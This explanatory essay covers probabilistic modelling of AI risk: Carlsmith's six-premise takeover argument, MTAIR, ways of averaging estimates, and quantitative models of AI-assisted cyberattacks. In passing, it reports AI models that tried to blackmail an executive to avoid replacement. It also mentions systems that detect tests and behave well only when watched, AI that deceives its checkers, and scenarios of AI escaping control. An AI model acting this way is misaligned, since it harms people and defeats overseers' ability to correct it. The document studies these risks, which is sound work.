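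Christiano's warning has a deadline, unlike most estimates of P(doom). If no takeover has happened by November 2029, people who took "high" to mean 90% will have good reason to trust his judgement less, because they understood him to give that outcome only a 10% chance. It would be hardly any evidence against him for people who took "high" to mean 20%, since on their reading he gave it an 80% chance.

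## Step-by-step probability models of AI takeover

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to an AI takeover into six premises and gave each a probability. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. Readers can see which part of his reasoning they dispute, which they couldn't do if he had only said "high risk" or "5%".

### Carlsmith's six premises

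Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an APS system with the wrong goal might try to gain it. Such a system would resist people's efforts to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup.

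| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
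| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". Low estimates for every premise gave about 1%, and high estimates gave about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new figures for each premise, so readers can't tell which premises account for the increase.

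Separate premises help people locate a disagreement. A critic who accepts all of Carlsmith's probabilities except the one for premise 3, and puts that at 10%, arrives at 1.3%. The critic and Carlsmith then know to argue about how hard it is to build safe systems.

### What evidence bears on each premise

Capability tests provide evidence about premise 1. Carlsmith based the 65% on forecasts of AI progress, and developments since then favour a higher figure. An APS system has to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows that AI can already do this in at least one area of research. Strategic awareness needs separate tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists a related precondition that researchers can examine in existing models, which is that some systems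 can identify themselves as AI and distinguish being in training from being in use.

The evidence on premise 2 comes from what developers build and customers buy. Developers now sell general-purpose systems that complete hours of programming work on their own. This weakens Carlsmith's main doubt, which was that collections of specialised programs, none of which plans or understands power, might do most of the work people want from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year gives them a strong reason to continue, although it doesn't show that customers need a system with strategic awareness. Carlsmith thought such awareness might also emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated.

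Becoming certain that powerful AI will arrive has a limited effect on Carlsmith's total, as it does on the superforecasters' estimates. If both premises were certain, the total would rise from 5.1% to 9.9%. Fast progress could also raise the 40% for premise 3, because that figure partly reflects the hope that researchers would have up to fifty years to work on the problem.

Premise 3 depends on whether developers can train systems not to seek power, and whether their tests would reveal a failure. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models from several companies access to email at a fictional firm that planned to replace them, and some of the models tried to blackmail an executive. The experiment shows that current training can leave such behaviour in place, but it gives little evidence about how hard the behaviour is to remove, which is what the premise is about. Carlsmith thought training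 strongly against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. To test that, researchers have to check whether a fix that works in one situation still works in very different ones.

Accident records are relevant to premise 4, but no AI system is known to have caused anywhere near $1 trillion in damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas, by Carlsmith's comparison) by seeking power. A few years without such a disaster are weak evidence, for the same reason as the other short clean records. Smaller incidents are hard to interpret because they show that the danger is real but also give people a reason to act. Carlsmith expected a good number of these "warning shots" before any trillion-dollar failure, and the 35% chance that premise 4 is false partly reflects the hope that people would respond well.

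No event of 2025 or 2026 tests premise 5 directly. War games and studies of how governments have handled earlier disasters could provide indirect evidence, but someone would have to judge how well those cases apply to an opponent that plans. Premise 6 is mostly a question of values. Some people think a future run by AI could be good, for example if the systems were conscious and their lives went well, and no experiment would settle whether that makes up for humanity's loss. The strongest new evidence supports the first two premises, but people who say 1% and people who say 40% disagree mostly about premises 3 to 5.

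### MTAIR and Cowen's challenge

Carlsmith's argument is a single chain, but researchers disagree about many questions that affect more than one link. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map those questions. The team started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements, reviewed the literature and consulted experts. Their map covers possible routes to high-level AI, how quickly its abilities might grow, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, what safety research might achieve and how people might lose control.

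The project later turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, which *A model based approach to AI existential risk* explains. The model is a diagram in which each box stands for a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Users set the six probabilities with sliders, or choose those of experts whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's work. The median overall probability among these reviewers was 9.15%. Users can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true, and the software combines these inputs into one probability.

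The team hoped that a shared model would help opponents talk to each other, as one had in California. Oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen there had argued for decades over what to do with old oil platforms. After analysts built a model that set out each side's assumptions and aims, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan.

In the discussion below the article, a defender of MTAIR argued that it answers Cowen because it sets out how the world might end as a series of causal steps. The defender pointed out that models of COVID-19 also combined equations for the spread of the virus with judgements about how people would behave, and that nobody expects an equation for whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a nuclear weapon; governments ask experts or run war games. Others replied that Cowen, as an economist, wanted a model that derived the danger from the incentives of AI companies,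 regulators, thieves and the AI systems themselves. One wrote that to an economist, "models and survey results are different things".

MTAIR meets Cowen's demand for a written model that critics can inspect, but not his demand for a test against data, because its main inputs are the same kind of personal judgement that surveys collect. Epidemiologists could check their judgements about behaviour against the next week's deaths, but MTAIR's users have no similar check for premises 4 and 5. Adding equations wouldn't provide one. One forum user built a simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly become less aligned once they can deceive people faster than people can check them. According to the user, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

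### Chimpanzees and ground sloths

Another forum user questioned whether Cowen's standard was reasonable. In the user's example, someone ten million years ago warns that the descendants of chimpanzee-like apes may one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths, huge animals that humans later helped to wipe out. A sceptic asks for a mathematical model tested against data. But the apes and sloths live on different continents, a sloth could crush an ape in a fight, and there is no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. The person can only offer a speculative story, perhaps that the apes' descendants might invent weapons. That story would have been right, even though a model fitted to the available data would have shown no danger.

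The example shows that a lack of fitted models is not evidence of safety. But it was chosen because the story came true. Ten million years ago, someone could have told similar stories about many other species, and nearly all of those stories would have been wrong. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about the six premises and suspects that visions of the future "of this type" are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered.

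The comparison with AI is also loose. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. Apes did nothing to steer human evolution, but people choose how to build and use AI. People can also respond to warnings, and *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a common tendency to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a predicted disaster.

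A causal story can also leave out the quantity that determines the outcome. Many stories of AI takeover involve systems that improve themselves, and a third forum user offered $300 for a model of that step alone. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines dig up the ore used to build more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, which turns code into a program that runs, can compile itself repeatedly with settings that make each version slightly more efficient, but this doesn't lead to explosive improvement. Both cases can be described as self-improvement, but they differ in how much each round of improvement adds to the next, which researchers could try to measure for AI.

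A convincing mechanism is a good reason to take a catastrophe seriously and look for evidence, but we can't tell from the mechanism alone whether the probability is 5% or 0.05%.

### How multiplying steps can mislead

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities covers only catastrophes in which all six premises hold. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might still seek power. Participants in an MTAIR workshop imagined a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, which might never cause the trillion dollars of damage that premise 4 requires. Leaving out these scenarios makes the total too low, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for them.

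As with the backup generators, ignoring links between the steps can distort the total, but here the error can go in either direction. For two steps that each have a 50% chance, assuming independence gives 25%. The right answer is 40% if the second happens in 80% of the cases where the first does, and 10% if it happens in 20% of them. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so multiplying them is correct as long as the person choosing them imagines that the earlier premises have come true, which is difficult. A world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage probably has poor safeguards, which makes premise 5 more likely than it seems today, so someone who overlooks this will set its probability too low. People in that world would also have had a terrible warning, which makes a forceful response more likely, and overlooking that will make the estimate too high.

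People may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so adding steps can lower the total. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps gets 26%, but with three steps would get 51%. The direction of the question matters even more. If the same person is told that humanity will *survive* only if six things go right, and again gives each 80%, survival has a 26% chance and catastrophe 74%. A reader in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* complained similarly that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that none will happen, which seemed far too confident.

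Carlsmith tried to check for these effects by restating the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, again about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he had spent a long time with the six-premise version and deliberately kept the two consistent. Anyone who starts with a feeling that the answer is about 5% can adjust the steps until they produce it, and the steps then explain that belief without independently supporting it.

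Estimating the total probability directly doesn't avoid these problems. As Carlsmith points out, a single overall guess can hide how many things would have to happen. The best use of the steps is to compare the product of their probabilities with a separate overall estimate and, if the two differ, find out why.

### Dissolving AI Risk

In the 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, Alex Bates argued that people who multiply single estimates overlook the effect of uncertainty about each one. Bates asked 42 readers of three online forums to estimate the probabilities of steps like Carlsmith's, assuming someone builds advanced AI. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave a probability of 18.7%.

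Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more. Many products were low because multiplying by another probability can lower a product but never raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and an answer of 100% on the sixth step leaves the product at 1.3%.

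The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of the 5,000 products was 9.65%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the products' odds, converted back into a probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A geometric mean multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root, so very small numbers pull it down strongly.

Part of the fall came from mixing different people's answers. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, the arithmetic mean was 17.3%. Mixing nearly halves the mean because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. In an extreme example suggested by a reader, one person gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their products are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Picking between their answers at random for each step gives an average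 product of only 2.6%, and nearly all the products combine answers from two views that nobody holds together. Mixing would make sense if people's answers were correlated only because of a general mood unrelated to the facts.

The choice of average matters more. The MTAIR team repeated the exercise with Carlsmith's own figures, adding more and more uncertainty around each one. The median total fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. For two uncertain quantities *x* and *y*, the mean of the product is

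E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where E stands for the mean, and the covariance, cov, is zero if the two are independent. Greater uncertainty about independent steps therefore leaves the mean of the product alone, as long as the mean of each step stays the same. It lowers the median because many products become very small while a few become large. If the argument is turned round, so that survival requires six successes, more uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival and the world seems *more* dangerous. Ignorance can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so the team called the effect an illusion.

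Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why astronomers see no alien civilisations. The effect is real there because the paper estimates the chance that the number of civilisations is zero, which depends on the whole spread of possibilities. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy has ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of seeing nobody. Someone who asks for the probability of an AI catastrophe, however, wants the average over the spread.

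### Which average a decision needs

Suppose a government has two models of AI takeover, one giving a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other 20%, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is (0.1% + 20%)/2, or about 10%. The geometric mean is √(0.001 × 0.2), or about 1.4%.

To choose between the arithmetic and geometric means, imagine 2,000 governments in this position, with the low model right for half of them and the high model right for the rest. The first thousand would suffer about one catastrophe and the second thousand about 200, for a total of 201, or about 10%. A planner using the geometric mean would expect only 28. Total losses grow in proportion to how often catastrophes happen, so a government that weighs losses by their probability needs the arithmetic mean.

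*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives another reason. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each event should get a third. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. Rescaling the figures fixes the total, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone also asked about the other two.

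Geometric averaging still has a good record for combining forecasters. A forum user compared it with arithmetic averaging on about 850 settled Metaculus questions, and geometric averaging of the odds got a slightly better Brier score, 0.116 against 0.122 (lower is better). A forecaster who gives a very low probability often knows something that the others don't, but the arithmetic mean barely changes whether that forecaster says 0.1% or one in a million. The arithmetic mean can also give a foolish result. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, it comes to about 1 in 100.

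The mistake in the lottery case is giving the tenth person's answer as much weight as the others. Anyone who knows how lotteries work would give it almost no weight, and the arithmetic mean would then be tiny too. The two models of AI takeover should also be weighted by how likely each is to be right. A government that uses 1.4% is acting as if the 20% model had only about a 7% chance of being right. It may have good reasons to believe that, but it should state them, because using the geometric mean discounts the 20% model without justifying the discount. The Metaculus result isn't such a reason, since it comes from questions whose answers people could check.

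Bates's advice to look at the spread as well as the average is sound when the government can investigate before it acts. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a $50 billion safeguard would certainly prevent it. Without the safeguard the expected loss is about $100 billion, so the government should buy it. But if research could reveal which model is right, the government would buy the safeguard only in the dangerous case and accept an expected loss of $1 billion in the other. If the two models are equally likely to be right, its average cost would fall from $50 billion to $25.5 billion, so the research would be worth up to $24.5 billion. If both models had given 10%, the research would be worth nothing.

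## AI risk models built on capability tests and incident data

Carlsmith chose the probabilities in his chain by judgement, and nobody could test the ones that people disputed most. Since 2025, researchers have tried to put measurements into chains of this kind. They started with cyberattacks, because standardised tests measure how well AI systems can hack, and police forces, government agencies and security companies keep records of what hackers do. As *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues, a test score is only an input to a risk estimate, and an analyst still has to estimate who would use the ability, against whom, and how much harm would follow.

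### From a test score to a sum of money

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method for building such models. They first choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, resemble past attacks and are likely to change with AI.

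The modelers then split each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. To get the chance of success, they multiply the chances of separate steps, such as getting into a network and copying its data, much as engineers do with an event tree.

The third step is to estimate every quantity as if attackers got no useful help from AI. The team bases these estimates on crime statistics and past cases, and an outside expert reviews them. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the team once falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three.

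They then pick tests that resemble the steps of the attack. For cyberattacks, they used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

In the fifth step, experts estimate how an AI system's test results affect the attack's chance of success. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the system is to get into the network if a certain puzzle is the hardest task the system can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. The test scores and many of the crime statistics are measurements, but the link between solving a puzzle and robbing a company still depends on judgement because no one has measured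 it.

Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, which avoids the mixing that pulled down the average in *Dissolving AI Risk*.

### Ransomware with and without AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One model concerns gangs of about ten criminals who break into small and medium-sized companies, copy their data, encrypt it and demand a ransom. Without AI, the team estimated that ten such gangs each make 200 attacks a year and succeed 6.4% of the time. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay. The yearly damage is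 therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

The ransom part of this estimate can be compared with data. The estimate implies that the ten gangs, with about 100 members between them, collect about $20 million a year. Perhaps 3,000 people work in the business, and if the others collect as much per person, ransoms total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The two totals are fairly close for such a rough calculation, but the 3,000 is also an estimate, and the comparison doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up most of the damage.

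To see what AI might change, here is the same calculation with some invented figures for gangs that use it:

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 250 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 12.8% | 2 | 52% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | 1 | 0% |
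| **Yearly damage** | **$102 million** | **$384 million** | **3.75** | **100%** |

The chance of success contributes most to the increase, but its share in dollars depends on the order in which you change the inputs. Doubling it first adds $102 million, while doubling it last adds $192 million. Logarithms remove the dependence on order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The total increase is 3.75-fold, and ln 3.75 = 1.32. Doubling the chance of success contributes ln 2 = 0.69 of that, or 52%. Murray and colleagues divide their results in the same way.

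Small improvements at every step of an attack can double its chance of success. An attack with nine steps succeeds 6.7% of the time if each step works 74% of the time, and 13.4% of the time if each step works 80% of the time. A test showing that AI is slightly better at every step may therefore matter more than one showing that it is excellent at a single step.

The simulation for gangs using late-2025 AI gave a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200. Its most common value, $103 million, is not comparable to the $102 million estimate without AI. The $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher.

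### Results for nine kinds of attack

The ransomware model has ten quantities to re-estimate for each of five test tasks, so every expert had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. For the other eight risk models, the team replaced the experts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. It then asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

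With the best AI scores of October 2025 (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench), the estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Estimated damage from phishing by amateurs increased most, because AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients. The estimates were higher still for an AI system that could solve all the tasks. No single input explained the increases across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought that attackers would lack the infrastructure for many more attacks or would attract police attention.

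In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that the available tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But some of the reduction arose because their uncertainty ranges with AI were often narrower and more symmetrical than those without it. For example, if four out of five draws are $1 million and the fifth is $16 million, the average is $4 million. If the fifth is $2 million instead, the average falls to $1.2 million, although the most likely value is still $1 million.

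The ransomware model is the only one for which both humans and simulated experts gave estimates. They mostly agreed on probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6%. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose much more with AI, in places by more than ten times as much. If the humans were right, the eight models without human experts may understate AI's effect. But one human expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every test task, however hard. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the models can help people compare attacks and decide which defences to strengthen.

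Analysts can also check a model against real incidents. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the ransomware model, a ten-person gang without AI succeeds about 13 times in a year. The comparison is loose, because the criminal stole data without necessarily encrypting it, and Anthropic's investigators published the case because it was remarkable. Still, the case shows that one person with AI can attack on the scale modelled for a whole gang.

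In November 2025 Anthropic reported another case that bears on the surprising result for espionage. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign, including finding weaknesses and copying data from government agencies and technology companies. The hackers evidently found AI worth using, but we still don't know whether they stole more than they would have without it, which is what the risk model is meant to estimate.

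### Two other designs

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond to it. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network that includes defences in the same diagram as the attack. Boxes in the network represent uncertain facts, arrows show which facts influence others, and tables give the probability of each fact for every combination of states of the facts that influence it. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one attack. Jackson and colleagues want a probability that people can compare with a limit and revise whenever new evidence arrives.

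A network with two boxes shows how the revision works (the numbers are invented). There is a 30% chance that an AI system can write phishing emails as well as an expert. If it can, a campaign succeeds 20% of the time, and otherwise 5%. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. Now testers try the system, and it passes a test that an expert-level system would pass 90% of the time and a weaker one 20% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it writes at expert level rises from 30% to

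(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%,

and the chance of a successful campaign rises to about 15%. In a larger network, the same test result would also change every other probability that depends on the system's writing ability.

Researchers enter experts' opinions into the model as if they were data. If an expert estimates 30% and is as confident as someone who has seen ten cases, the estimate counts as three successes in ten. If researchers then observe nine successes in 20 real cases, the combined estimate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The expert's opinion affects the estimate less as researchers observe more cases.

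*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the design has limits. The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network doesn't represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The probability tables also grow very quickly. A fact that depends on ten yes-or-no facts needs 1,024 probabilities, and there is little data to estimate them.

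Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system instead of a chosen attack. They go through its capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect, and look for dangers in each. They work forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the features that would allow them. This should reveal dangers that nobody would find by studying past attacks, though Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios could become overwhelming. The basic formula is

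P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

For instance, multiplying probabilities of 90%, 5% and 2% gives 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands rather than exact figures like this one, and they write down the assumptions behind each choice. Bands suit the quality of the evidence, but they can hide useful changes. A safeguard that cut the risk from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 2,200 would leave it in the same band if that band ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

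### An experiment on one link

Researchers can sometimes replace an expert's guess with an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI systems made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This result is direct evidence about one part of a biological attack model, the chance that an untrained person can do the laboratory work.

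A negative trial result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. In a trial with two groups of 76 people, assume that 10% of those without AI finish the tasks, a figure invented for illustration. The trial would find a significant difference nearly nine times in ten if AI tripled that rate to 30%, but only about four times in ten if AI doubled it to 20%. A negative result would then be good evidence against a tripling but weak evidence against a doubling. Missing a doubling matters because doubling one probability in a chain doubles the product of the whole chain. If fewer than 10% finished without AI, the trial would detect either effect less often.

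The result also applies only to the AI systems in the trial. By December 2026 those systems are well over a year old, and newer ones are much more capable. Murray and colleagues prefer standardised tests because anyone can cheaply repeat them on each new system, while a trial takes months to organise.

Even a current laboratory trial would leave out the rest of the attack. Someone has to want to cause an epidemic, and they also have to obtain the materials, choose a suitable pathogen, make enough of it and release it without being stopped. AI might help with planning or encourage more people to try, but a laboratory trial doesn't measure either effect. A real attacker may also have some training and more time than a trial volunteer. Murray and colleagues mention researchers who have estimated how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if a trial gave a certain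 result, but those estimates depend on judgement about everything outside the laboratory.

A trial can also test a risk model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that, before adding a trial's result to the model, modelers compare it with the predictions of the model's experts. If the experts expected AI to triple the success rate and it made little difference, their estimates for links that nobody can test also deserve less trust.

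### Weak points that the models share

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, and the unsolved problems it lists apply to all of these designs. One is how to estimate harm from test results. The participants thought standardised tests were most useful for showing that an ability exists, and much less useful for estimating how often people will use it or what the results will be. Developers can also train a system in ways that raise its score without making it more capable in practice, and some systems can detect when they are being tested.

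Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, which the paper calls rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these links is laborious, because ten inputs form 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues partly address this by making each step's probability depend on the test score and the success of the previous step. However, they don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. This omission can make the estimate too low, just as mixing different people's answers did in *Dissolving AI Risk*.

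The estimate without AI is also becoming harder to make. Criminals now use AI for so many purposes that soon there may be few recent attacks without it, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. The older records are inconsistent. In the sources Murray and colleagues collected, the average ransom payment ranges from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, partly because security companies survey different victims in different years.

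The hardest problem is checking the final answer. Murray and colleagues propose that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals hardly move, something in the model is wrong. This test would catch a very large error, but smaller ones are harder to detect because other changes also affect the totals. Ransom payments, for example, fell by about 36% in 2024, according to Chainalysis, while AI was improving. Fewer victims were paying, so the fall isn't evidence that AI failed to help the attackers. For catastrophes, there are no yearly totals to check against. The nine cyberattack models also contain little information about extreme events, because the experts gave ranges for the *average* damage. If rare attacks cause most of the harm from cyberattacks, as rare epidemics do for disease outbreaks, the estimates are probably too low.

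The workshop's participants favoured building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage and still both predict that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, which may be enough to make a decision. But models that rely on the same experts or tests can produce similar results because they contain the same mistakes.

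### Why loss of control is harder to model

Misuse is at least partly a familiar kind of crime. Analysts know roughly how many ransomware gangs exist, what they want and how they operate, so they can ask how AI changes each of these. If an AI system escapes human control, the system itself is the attacker. This could not have happened before AI existed, so the third step of Murray and colleagues' method has no baseline to start from. There is also no agreed list of the steps in such an attack, whereas for cyberattacks the team could use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

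Capability tests are also less informative about loss of control than about misuse. To estimate misuse, an analyst can combine a test of what the system can do with evidence about what criminals want. Loss of control also depends on what the system will *try* to do, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only while people are watching, which would make a good result ambiguous. Nobody can count attempts per year either, because the number depends on the system's aims, which developers don't know how to measure reliably.

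When analysts use an AI system as a simulated expert and ask it how dangerous systems like it are, any bias it has about such systems enters the estimate. Analysts can check at least some of its answers about software flaws or ransoms against records, but they have almost no records of loss of control.

### Developers' verdicts

AI companies usually publish verdicts in words. Their safety policies describe abilities that would require stronger safeguards, and their staff test each new system and judge whether it has reached one of these thresholds. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) records that the company already treated an earlier system as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that are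 not novel. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the verdict on Mythos but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Even a reader who trusts that verdict can't tell whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The thresholds are also often vague. Jackson and colleagues compared companies' policies on cyberattacks and found phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and "sufficient uplift", with no definition of how much uplift would count. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using AI. A few policies were more specific. The start-up Magic included a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, which outsiders could at least try to measure. An early draft of OpenAI's policy suggested that a system might be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity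 of people carrying out cyber operations, but the company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

They also object that many policies compare a new system with AI that is already available. If each release raises the risk by 20% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after five releases the risk is about two and a half times the original. A comparison with a world without AI would show the whole increase, but that kind of baseline is becoming harder to find.

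## Expressing ignorance separately from probability

A probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. One has studied the question for years and found strong reasons on both sides. The other knows almost nothing and picked a figure that seemed cautious. A government given only the number couldn't tell these estimates apart, though it might act on the first and fund research after the second.

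### Weight of evidence

John Maynard Keynes described this problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He compared an urn holding equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose mixture nobody knows. He gave drawing a white ball a probability of one half in both cases, but we know more about the first urn. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its weight. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. He was unsure how much weight should matter in making decisions.

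People often try to show a lack of evidence by giving a range of probabilities. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 30% to 95% for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama complained that such probabilities "disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a range always implies a single number. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible, the situation is like drawing a ball from one of two urns, one with 40% red balls and the other with 80%, without knowing which is which. The chance of drawing a red ball is 60%.

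Converting a range to a single probability works only if you can say how plausible each value in the range is. For a range from 0.01% to 10%, the average is about 5% if every value is equally plausible. If each tenfold step is equally plausible, so that 0.01% to 0.1% gets as much weight as 1% to 10%, the average is 1.4%. Someone who knows too little to choose between these two weightings can give a range but not a single probability.

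According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Obama concluded that the odds of bin Laden being in the Abbottabad compound were about 50/50. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that reading and says Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean either that the chances are even or that the speaker has no idea.

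In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three parts. The first is the reliability of the evidence, meaning how little the estimate depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand. A doctor who thinks a patient is free of a rare disease only because it is rare has less reliable evidence than one who has run many tests. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, or how far informed people could disagree. The third is responsiveness, or how much the estimate might change if the analyst learned more.

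An estimate can be based on reliable evidence and still change a lot with new information. NASA had reliable evidence for its estimate of a 3.1% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, and informed people had little room to disagree, but a few more nights of observation could bring the estimate close to zero.

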